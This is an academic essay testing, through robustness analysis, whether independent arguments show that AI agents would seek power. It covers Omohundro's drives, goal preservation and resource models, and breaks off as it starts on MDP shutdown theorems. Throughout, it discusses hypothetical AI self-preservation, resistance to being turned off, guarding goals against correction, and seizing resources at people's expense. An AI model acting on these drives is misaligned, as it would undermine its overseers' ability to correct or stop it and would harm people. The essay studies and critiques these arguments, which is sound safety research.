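# Do Independent Arguments Agree That AI Agents Would Seek Power? A Robustness Analysis of Instrumental Convergence

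## The claim that most goals call for power, and how robustness analysis tests it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals give agents reason to pursue the same means. A chess program, a system that designs vaccines and a machine built to count grains of sand have very different goals, but according to the claim, each would do better if it stayed in operation, kept its goal intact and controlled more money, energy or computing power. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about the claim because, if true, it would help them predict how agents will behave even when nobody knows the agents' goals. Many of them group these means under the word "power" and conclude that capable AI agents would tend to seek it.

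Several derivations (arguments or theorems) conclude that most goals call for power, or something close to it. The oldest are informal. In them, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe a rational agent and work out what would help it. Later work includes a mathematical model of an agent that shifts resources among regions, a family of theorems about Markov decision processes (models in which an agent moves from state to state and collects reward), and results in decision theory about agents with randomly drawn goals. Information theory also provides a measure of how much control an agent has over its own future.

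Some papers cite several of these arguments together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) refers to several arguments and case studies as "strongly suggesting" that self-preservation and power-seeking will emerge whatever the initial goal. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, cites Bostrom's thesis and a theorem about Markov decision processes together as theoretical work establishing that capable systems might develop such goals. When people working in such different formal languages keep reaching the same conclusion, their agreement can seem like evidence for it.

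When several arguments conclude that AI agents would seek power, their agreement might strengthen the case for that conclusion. But they might all start from the same assumption, in which case their agreement adds little support. Biologists and philosophers of science use robustness analysis to tell these situations apart. Because "agents would seek power" combines several claims, we have to separate them before applying the method here.

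### Goals, expected utility and options

A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it serves a final goal. For example, a violinist who saves for a better instrument pursues money instrumentally and may pursue music for its own sake. An artificial agent's final goal could be nearly anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Even a very intelligent agent might want only to calculate decimal places of pi forever. The argument that AI agents would seek power therefore has to work without assuming a particular final goal.

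Formal work represents a final goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent values more. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips that exist. One machine makes 100 paperclips for certain; another makes 500 with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. The second has an expected utility of 0.3 × 500 = 150, so an agent that maximizes expected utility picks it, although it will usually end up with nothing. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that it is a substantive assumption that agents maximize expected utility, because it restricts how an agent pursues its goals, though not which goals it has. Tarsney is sceptical of a popular justification for the assumption, which holds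 that optimization would weed out all other agents because they are open to sure losses.

"Most goals favour this act" usually means that an agent would probably choose the act if its goal were drawn from a goal distribution, which is a probability distribution over the final goals an agent might have. Counting goals doesn't work because there are infinitely many utility functions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences in a one-off decision, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second.

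Suppose, as a toy case, that an agent ranks three possible outcomes, A, B and C, in an order we don't know. With no reason to expect one order over another, we give each of the six possible orders a probability of one sixth. The agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to A, and the right door lets the agent choose between B and C. Its favourite outcome is A in two of the six orders and B or C in the other four, so it goes right with probability two thirds.

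The agent goes through the right door because doing so leaves it a larger option set, even though nobody gave it a preference for having choices. An agent's option set contains the outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can still bring about. The left door leaves only one outcome. The right door leaves B, C and, if the agent can toss coins, every gamble between the two. Tarsney calls a goal distribution like this one symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally probable goal. Symmetry expresses ignorance about an agent's goals, and is not a finding about how AI systems acquire theirs.

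### One thesis, three claims

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He says this holds for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He hardly mentions power as such. Later writers made power central, and Tarsney suggests this was natural because an agent that survives, knows more and owns more can do more about whatever it cares about.

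The word "implying" in that statement marks a large step from one claim to another. Gallow separates the two claims, and so does Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which gives them useful names. Goal Realization is the claim that having certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

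Gallow uses his own life to show that an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. To know whether an agent will pursue something, one needs to know what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed, what would happen if it failed and what else the agent could do instead. Informal discussions often skip this by saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to get some good, which can mean either that the good would be useful to the AI or that the AI will pursue it. Gallow calls sliding from the first claim to the second a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim and then using a harder one.

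The two doors show how much a penalty can matter even when the goals are random. Suppose the agent's three outcomes have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, in an unknown order, and going through the right door subtracts a fixed amount of utility. If the penalty is 0.4, the agent still goes right in four of the six orders. If it is 0.6, the agent goes right only when A is its worst outcome, which happens in two of the six orders. Most agents now go left, even though the right door leads to the same options as before and those options include the agent's favourite in four of the six orders.

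One reply is that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller drawbacks in seeking power than people do. Bostrom relies on a similar assumption. He grants that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge, that an agent without an easy way to expand may not find expansion worthwhile, and that an agent who arrives after its competitors may have nothing left to take. His boldest claims concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which would need to launch only one self-replicating probe to open up much of the observable universe. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so assuming small drawbacks already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems right if goals are spread evenly over everything possible, since an agent is then as likely to dislike launching probes as to like it. Gallow's answer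 has less force against an agent that cares only about some end state, for which the only drawback of a probe is the matter and energy it uses.

Even Goal Pursuit leaves open how much an agent would pursue, and at whose expense. Thorstad points out that he wants his monthly pay but would not rob a bank, even though he would have plenty of uses for the money, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So he adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things useful to their goals to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments that AI poses an existential risk through power-seeking need this claim, and a derivation that fully establishes Goal Realization may provide no support for it.

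The word "power" is also ambiguous. Gallow observes that if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any downside, then power is trivially useful, as even birthday candles would be if having them had no downside. If it means having more options, the claim that power is useful is substantive and may be false, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them. Two derivations can therefore both conclude that "power" is convergent but establish different claims.

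### Several false models and one result

Robustness analysis checks whether different models of the same thing give the same result, and identifies what in the models produces that result. The population biologist Richard Levins set out the idea in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) because his field had no realistic models to rely on. He wrote that a faithful model of a living community might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a researcher a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, or understand the answer if they did. Biologists therefore use simplifying assumptions, which are false or unrealistic but make a model solvable. They then have to ask whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

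Levins's remedy was to study one problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they agree, the result is probably not an artefact of any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. His example was the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model allowed only two distinct habitats, and another a continuous range of them. Neither included genetics, so Levins added a third model with a simple genetic system, and it also supported the proposition.

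Levins's second example is more useful for thinking about power. It concerns the proposition that a population able to grow faster will be smaller on average. This follows from the logistic equation, the textbook model in which a population grows towards a ceiling that its environment sets. It also follows from a rather different model with many species of predators and prey and no ceiling. Levins still rejected the proposition. He argued that in both models a high growth rate speeds up a population's rise and also its crash after it overshoots, and nobody had meant "growth rate" to include a faster crash.

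The result is also fragile, and it can reverse if outside predators remove a fixed share of the population. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a removal rate of 0.2, the logistic population settles at 600 when its growth rate is 0.5 and at 800 when the rate is 1. When models agree, we therefore still need to work out where the agreement comes from.

The philosopher of science Michael Weisberg turned Levins's remarks into a procedure. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, describes four steps, which a theorist may take partly at the same time:

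1. Examine a group of similar but distinct models, diverse enough that the choice of models does not decide the outcome, and see whether they share a result.
2. Look for the common structure, the part that all the models share and that produces the result. Together with the result it gives a robust theorem, a conditional statement: other things equal, where the common structure is present, the common result follows.
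3. Interpret the mathematics as a description of something in the world.
4. Vary the situation to find out what defeats the theorem, and so replace the vague "other things equal" with definite conditions.

A robust theorem is conditional, so it predicts nothing alone. Weisberg says that anyone who wants to use it must also ask how often the common structure occurs in real systems of the relevant kind, and how equal other things have to be. (Philosophers still argue over whether robustness adds any confirmation of its own.)

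The models can differ in several ways, and some differences matter more than others. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the numbers in a model change, such as when the toll in the two-door example is lowered from 0.4 to 0.1. It has structural robustness if it still holds when the model's mechanisms change, such as when a second agent is added to guard the right door. It has representational robustness if it still holds in another mathematical framework, such as one that measures the agent's control in bits of information and doesn't use utilities.

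Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) write in *Robustness analysis* that models from different frameworks are intuitively more likely to be independent of one another, but that agreement across such models is hard to find. The derivations about power appear to agree in this way, which is part of their appeal. Houkes and colleagues also repeat the philosopher William Wimsatt's warning about "illusory robustness", the error of presuming, on thin evidence, that derivations are independent. Houkes and Vaesen argue in *Robust!* that a robust result is only as credible as the family of models the theorist chose to examine. If every model in the family assumes a frictionless plane, their agreement, however widespread, does not support that assumption.

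### Predators, prey and pesticide

Weisberg's main example started with fish. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic fell off, and the catch statistics showed predatory fish gaining ground on their prey. When the fleets went back to work, the ratio shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had reached independently. Write V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

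dV/dt = rV − (aV)P

dP/dt = b(aV)P − mP

Prey multiply at the rate r and predators die at the rate m. The parameter a measures how readily a predator catches prey, and b is the number of new predators produced per prey caught. Both populations rise and fall forever, and their averages over time equal the values at which neither would change. Setting both rates of change to zero gives P = r/a for predators and V = m/(ab) for prey. The ratio of average prey to average predators is therefore V/P = m/(rb).

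A general pesticide, one that kills both species, lowers r and raises m. Fishing has much the same effect. Both changes increase m/(rb), so the number of prey per predator rises. This is the Volterra principle. For example, if r = 0.6, a = 0.01, b = 0.2 and m = 0.3, there are on average 150 prey and 60 predators, or 2.5 prey per predator. If a pesticide lowers r to 0.5 and raises m to 0.4, the average number of prey rises to 200, even though the pesticide kills prey, and the average number of predators falls to 50, which makes 4 prey per predator.

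The model is crude. Its prey never run out of food, and its predators never get full. Weisberg therefore follows the principle into altered models. One adds crowding: the growth of the prey slows as they approach a ceiling K, so that r becomes r(1 − V/K). Another keeps the crowding and also caps the number of prey that a predator can catch in a given time. With K at 1,000 and the cap at 5, the same pesticide has these effects on the balance point, where neither population changes:

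| Model | Prey and predators, no pesticide | Prey and predators, with pesticide | Prey per predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 150 and 60 | 200 and 50 | 2.5, rising to 4.0 |
| With crowding | 150 and 51 | 200 and 40 | 2.9, rising to 5.0 |
| With crowding and a cap on catches | 178 and 59 | 255 and 48 | 3.0, rising to 5.4 |

The effect keeps the same direction even as the numbers change. Other features of the original model are much less robust. Its endless regular swings disappear once crowding affects the prey even slightly, so anyone who believed in the swings because the equations predicted them would have been relying on a simplification.

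The principle holds in all three models because they share a structure. In each, the number of predators per prey at the balance point is rb/m multiplied by the crowding factor, 1 − V/K, which is 1 in the original model. The pesticide lowers r and raises m. Predators that die faster also need more prey to keep up their numbers, so V rises and the crowding factor falls or stays the same. The ratio of predators to prey therefore falls. Weisberg describes the shared structure as one in which the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the abundance of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the abundance of prey. Where that holds, other things being equal, a general pesticide favours the prey. Weisberg and Reisman later found the same effect in a different framework, simulations that track individual animals.

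*The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) later showed that all of Weisberg's equation models are special cases of one more general model. In that model, the principle follows from two conditions: as prey become more numerous, growth per head of prey must not increase, and the number of prey each predator catches must increase. The models agreed because, for this purpose, they were one model. This doesn't refute the principle, but it makes the agreement less surprising. It also shows exactly what the principle depends on, which is arguably more useful than another model that agrees.

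It also showed when the principle fails. In a small population, growth per head may rise with numbers, and if it rises steeply enough, the pesticide can favour the predators. The same can happen if predators catch fewer prey as the prey multiply, for instance because the prey are toxic. Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle for every system in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Their statement was too broad, because a population can meet that condition while its growth per head is rising. In addition, in some models with a cap on catches, the populations cycle without settling down, and the balance point then need not equal the measured average.

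### What to ask of each derivation

The derivations about power are harder to compare than these predator models because they differ more from one another. In the easy cases, Weisberg says, the common structure is the same piece of mathematics in every model. Where the frameworks differ, theorists may have to rely on judgement about which structures are relevantly similar. It helps to ask the same questions about every derivation before comparing any two of them.

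An argument may assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, that goals follow a particular distribution, that the environment is of a particular kind, and that costs are low or absent. The double doors example assumes all four. Arguments may also differ in whether they conclude that power would be useful, that agents would pursue it, or that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe, and "power" may mean options, resources or something else. The meaning of "likely" also needs checking, because Gallow counts an act as convergent if an agent choosing among n acts picks it with a probability above 1/n. With ten acts, a probability of 11 percent would be enough.

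In the two-door example, most goals no longer favour the right-hand door if going through it carries a penalty of 0.6. The result also fails if the goal distribution is not symmetric. If the agent's builder made A its favourite outcome nine times in ten, the agent will go left nine times in ten, however many rooms lie behind the right-hand door.

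## Omohundro's basic drives and the resource model built to formalize them

The oldest derivation does not use a goal distribution. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that certain tendencies will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", even those with harmless goals. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is a version of Goal Pursuit, the claim about what agents will pursue, with an exception for agents whose designers counteract the drives.

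Omohundro's running example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in March 2008, he said that unless the robot is designed very carefully, it will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He counts any system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. This definition is the argument's main premise, and each drive comes from adding a further assumption about the agent or its situation.

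### The drives one by one

An agent that can rewrite its own software can make itself better at everything it does afterwards, but this is worthwhile only if it has enough time left to benefit. Suppose a chess robot has 1,000 days left and can spend 10 of them on a change that lets it play 5 percent more games a day. It will then play as many games as the unmodified robot would in 990 × 1.05 = 1,039.5 days, so the change is worth making. If it has only 100 days left, the same change gives it the equivalent of 94.5 days, so it would play more games by leaving its code alone. Omohundro assumes a long future when he says that a more efficient system performs better "forever".

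He also doubts that designers could block this drive. If they gave the agent a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a proxy agent to run the improved version, or add a new software layer on top of the old one and change only that. He cites the human self-improvement industry, which he put at $8 billion, as a sign of how strong the drive is. But people are mixed evidence. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the argument's hidden assumptions, points out that many people reject high-powered careers and some trade cognitive ability for other pleasures. These people either count against the thesis or show that its idea of self-improvement is too narrow.

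An agent that plans to rewrite itself has to know its goals, because future versions of it will make further changes, and it wants those changes to serve its present goals. If it likes both chess and checkers, it also needs some way to weigh one against the other. Omohundro concludes that it will write its goals down as a utility function and become a rational maximizer. He takes the expected utility theorem to show that any agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. In his example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards. Competitors in a market or an ecosystem exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a self-improving AI would look for every possible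 weakness in itself and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

The argument for this drive assumes that avoiding sure losses is enough to justify a redesign. Tarsney's doubts about sure-loss arguments apply here, and *AI prediction case study 5* also identifies the move to a utility function as a key assumption. The order of the argument is also a problem. Losing resources is bad only for an agent that has a use for them, so this step already depends on the usefulness of resources, which Omohundro argues for last.

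Once an agent has a utility function, it will protect that function from change. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. Its present utility function gives a very low value to a future full of burning books, so the agent guards against the change. The argument works only because the agent uses its present utility function to judge every future, including futures in which it would have a different one.

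Omohundro allows exceptions to the claim that agents will protect their utility functions from change. An agent that values the time during which its stored utility function reads zero should set the function to zero. An agent whose function takes up a lot of memory might delete parts it never expects to use. In a more realistic case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent makes its threats credible by adding a desire for revenge, even when revenge sets back its other goals, and showing the changed function to its rivals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement, adds that agents will accept changes when the alternative is worse. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

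On Omohundro's argument, an agent has reason to protect the pursuit of its goal, and its own survival matters only as a means to that. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a conditional whose key clause is "being turned off means that you play no chess". A robot that wants to play good chess should therefore try to stay on. But if it only wanted good chess to exist, and a better program stood ready to replace it, the clause would give it no reason to resist being turned off. The 2013 restatement points in the same direction, since an agent there can protect itself by making copies or proxies that pursue the same goal.

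Omohundro's argument for the drive to acquire resources is his shortest. He says that more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help achieve almost all goals, and that an agent has no built-in concern for whoever it hurts in getting them. The danger comes from this lack of concern, because an agent that wanted energy but also cared about its neighbours might buy the energy or do without.

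### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for protecting one's goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is meant to need only means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She has not failed to pursue a goal of hers, because she no longer has that goal on Tuesday.

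The obvious reply is that Ronya acted irrationally on Monday. A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* makes this argument using the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic responds that an agent is irrational if it neglects a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it still has the goal when it fails.

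A numerical example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day for two days, but after the first day it could switch to wanting cakes and would then make 10 cakes on the second. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, both choices score 20 and it has no reason to protect its goal. Another commenter observes that an agent of this second kind would have a strange incentive to give itself very easy goals at once.

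Southan replies in the same discussion that the paper isn't about particular utility functions and doesn't predict what AIs will do. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and denies only that rationality requires it. He also accepts that people may have other reasons to expect AIs to keep their goals, though these require more assumptions than Omohundro or Bostrom wanted to make.

The critic seems right about Omohundro's agent, which by this stage is a maximizer that rates all futures with its present utility function. Such an agent would give letting its goal lapse a low score. Gallow, using decision theory, also finds a bias towards preserving desires, even randomly selected ones. But the timing problem does show that ordinary means-rationality is not enough for the result. The argument needs an agent that judges the future by its present goal, and it needs a reason to expect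 AI systems to be like that.

### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to say that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. The paper criticizes Bostrom's version of this premise, but Omohundro's argument relies on it too.

On a natural definition, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This definition needs a baseline, and two candidates each give the wrong result in some cases. If the baseline is the chance of success when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet a job applicant who will be hired only if he stops pestering the department promotes his goal by doing nothing. The other candidate is the chance of success if the agent doesn't perform the act. Suppose a letter to the head of department would secure the job, and so would a letter to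 the dean, which the applicant would otherwise send. Writing to the head of department then doesn't raise his chances, although it guarantees him the job.

Sharadin's remedy is to compare acts with one another. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal G if and only if Pr(G | φ) > Pr(G | ψ). He argues that naming the alternative undermines the alarming conclusion. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but that should worry us only if AIs will often have to choose between these two options. Similarly, eating people rather than poison will promote almost any goal that a man called Brett has, but this is no reason to be afraid of him.

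The frightening comparison is between extreme and moderate amounts of resources, and Sharadin argues that the claim is false there for many goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum, a dollar will do as well as a million. Somebody might reply that we should expect a superintelligent agent to have greedier goals. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to think so, and that the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about the goal's content. He also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, and concludes that this doesn't rescue the argument either.

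A strict maximizer that wants a stick of gum could still use a million dollars. It could pay the shopkeeper to keep a stick back, which might raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. If it could get the money without giving anything up, that small gain would be reason enough to want it. But Sharadin thinks that reasons to acquire extreme resources, if they exist, are probably very weak, and a weak reason decides what an agent does only when nothing weighs against it. Whether an agent would seek such resources therefore depends largely on what it must give up to get them and what else it cares about.

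### A universe of regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model that makes both of these explicit. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and they credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein. They set out to express Omohundro's intuitions mathematically, and they write that the model is "not intended to be surprising" and that anyone who already finds his arguments obvious will find the theorems trivial. The model's agreement with Omohundro is therefore hardly an independent check.

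The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action there, which determines the region's next state. The agent also owns a pool of resources. It can allocate some of the pool to each region, and the allocation determines which actions it can take there. Each region then returns resources to the pool, possibly more or fewer than it received. Anything the agent didn't allocate stays in the pool. Resources can include energy and matter, and also technology, such as a machine that certain actions require.

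The agent's utility is a sum over regions, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), and depends only on the final state. The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total utility. It acts in every region at once, and regions can affect each other only through the pool.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning the agent does not value anything that happens there for its own sake. They call an action null if it produces no new resources. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it and at least one action produces new resources. If the plan needs no resources to start, it is a free lunch. Their example of an action that recovers the resources it uses is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires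 every step to return at least what went into it.

### Why spare resources never hurt and sometimes help

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i and has an optimal strategy b. If there is a cheap lunch in region i that uses only resources b leaves free there, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. The proof considers the case where b takes only null actions there and replaces them with the cheap lunch. The resource pool is never smaller than before, so the agent can still carry out the rest of b. The other regions end up in the same states, and the agent doesn't care how region i ends up, so the new strategy has the same utility as b.

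This shows only that an optimal agent may take the resources; it could equally well leave them. For Theorem 2, let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without new resources from region i, and let v be the utility it can get from them with a plan that uses resources from a cheap lunch in region i. If v > u and the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. Indifference means that region i is worth a constant c whatever happens to it, so taking the resources gives v + c, while any strategy with only null actions there gives at most u + c.

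Theorem 3 allows the agent to care a little about the state of region i. Let Δuᵢ = max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If v > u + Δuᵢ, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action there. Taking the resources yields at least v + min Uᵢ, while a strategy with only null actions yields at most u + max Uᵢ. The first total is larger because v − u exceeds Δuᵢ.

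The condition v > u is the kind of comparison Sharadin asks for, because it compares the best outcome without the region's resources to an outcome with them. If a goal needs only a dollar that the agent already has, v equals u and Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

The proofs are short because owning resources never hurts an agent in the model. An agent can always leave a resource in the pool, so extra resources never shrink its option set. Storage uses no resources, having more choices doesn't slow the agent down, and no one resents its wealth. The agent also acts in every region at once, so working in one never keeps it from working in another.

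The conclusion of Theorem 2 is also weaker than it may sound. An agent that took one useful resource from region i and then left for good would satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write in their introduction that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but to get from taking one resource to taking all of them, we also have to assume that the agent always has a use for the next one.

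### A small Bit Universe

In the model's worked example, the Bit Universe, the agent always has a use for more resources. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each time step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The agent values 1s and gives each region a weight that determines how much a 1 there is worth.

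Take two regions of four cells and an agent that starts with no energy. Region G contains 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1. Region H contains 0110, and the agent gives it no weight. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn half of G to flip the other half, and it ends with two 1s. If it uses H for fuel, it can do this:

| Step | Action | Region H | Energy left | Region G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
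| Start | none | 0110 | 0 | 0000 |
| 1 | Burn in H | X110 | 1 | 0000 |
| 2 | Burn in H, flip in G | XX10 | 1 | 1000 |
| 3 | Burn in H, flip in G | XXX0 | 1 | 1100 |
| 4 | Burn in H, flip in G | XXXX | 1 | 1110 |
| 5 | Flip in G | XXXX | 0 | 1111 |

The agent ends with a utility of 4 and has burned every bit in H. Each burn is a free lunch, and here u = 2 and v = 4, so Theorem 2 applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when the agent cares about all the other regions and they contain at least as many 0s as H has cells, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in H or all but one. One bit can be left unburned when strategies tie. For example, if another region with the same weight as G held a fifth 0, the agent could burn that 0 instead of the last bit in H and still end with four 1s.

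If the agent also values H, with each 1 there worth w, the states of H range in value from 0 to 4w. Then Δu = 4w, and Theorem 3 applies if 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 0.5. Below that weight the agent still burns all of H. At w = 0.75 it does better by keeping the two 1s in H, burning the two 0s there and one 0 in G, and flipping the other three bits in G. That gives 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for burning all of H. The agent still takes fuel from H, although Theorem 3 no longer guarantees this.

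At w = 2, the agent burns nothing in H but burns three of the 0s in G to get the resources for flips. It finishes with 1111 in H and a single 1 in G, for a utility of 9. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, in general, the agent either uses up a region or rearranges it to suit itself. Either outcome would be worse for people who lived in H and liked it as 0110.

An agent would leave H alone only if it valued H as it is. The Bit Universe has no such agents, but the general model allows them. Suppose the agent gets utility c if H is still 0110 at the end and nothing from H otherwise. Leaving H alone then gives 2 + c and burning it gives 4, so the agent spares H if c is above 2 and burns it if c is below 2. The bound in Theorem 3 is exact in this case, because the agent must value the region's current state by as much as the region's resources could add elsewhere.

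That amount doesn't fall when the agent has plenty of fuel elsewhere. If the regions it cares about contain a hundred 0s, it can make fifty 1s without using H and fifty-two with it, so the gain is still 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason this way against the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. To show that an AI would spare Earth, they argue, one has to show that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields, which is hard to believe when each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

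They answer Mark Waser, who argued that cooperation is itself a convergent means, in a similar way. In their model, an agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would, and they think it is reasonable to expect this only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Both answers depend on what an agent must give up to acquire resources, which the theorems do not estimate. In the Bit Universe, an agent gives up nothing by burning and is under no time pressure. A real agent that had to choose between two places to mine might never mine the poorer one.

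### What the model assumes

The theorems apply to one agent at a time and don't use a distribution over goals. They cover any agent that is indifferent to some region, or cares about it only weakly, as long as the region has something the agent can use. To conclude that most goals lead to taking resources, we would also have to know that most goals leave out large parts of the world. A goal like making paperclips plausibly does. But if we drew the value of every state of every region independently from a continuous range, almost no agent would be exactly indifferent to any region, and many would care about a region more than Theorem 3 allows.

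Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that designers can avoid building agents that maximize a utility function, or can choose goals that give the agent the right incentives in the regions where people live. They therefore do not conclude that powerful AI systems must be dangerous.

They also acknowledge that the model is simple. Its agent is a perfect maximizer, which they describe as more or less omniscient. They expect a powerful system that only approximates maximization to strip the same regions if it could work out how, but they say the model can't be used to predict when a limited agent would start to do this. Separate regions are also unrealistic, since there are no such boundaries in physics. Summing over regions excludes goals about how regions relate to one another, such as wanting two of them to match. And because only the final state counts, an agent can object to theft along the way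 only if the theft changes that state.

The model's remaining limitation is that the agent stands outside its universe, so nothing that happens there can damage it or change its utility function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent death only crudely, by stipulating that if certain regions enter certain states, the agent's actions have no effect from then on. They can represent greater intelligence by letting an agent act more often once it owns certain resources, but they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". The theorems therefore formalize only the drive to acquire resources. The model assumes from the start that the agent is a rational maximizer with a fixed goal, and it adds little to Omohundro's arguments about self-protection and self-improvement.

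## Optimal policies in Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), being switched off is one of the states an agent can enter. The resource model doesn't allow for this, because its agent stands outside the modelled universe. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses MDPs to prove what optimal agents tend to do when nobody knows their goals. Its theorems depend on which futures an agent can choose between, rather than on resources. Their best-known consequence is that most goals give an agent reason to avoid being shut down.

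### States, rewards and visits

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function, which represents the final goal, assigns each state a number that the agent receives at every time step it spends there. A policy specifies an action for each state.

With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest possible expected total of discounted reward.

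Turner and colleagues explain their results with a small environment of eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Shutting down puts it in a terminal state, Off, which it can never leave. Going left takes it through an entrance state into a room with two states, L1 and L2. It can stay in L1, but from L2 it has to go back to L1. Going right takes it through another entrance state into a room with states R1 and R2, where it can stay in either state or move between them. Once the agent leaves the start, it can never return.

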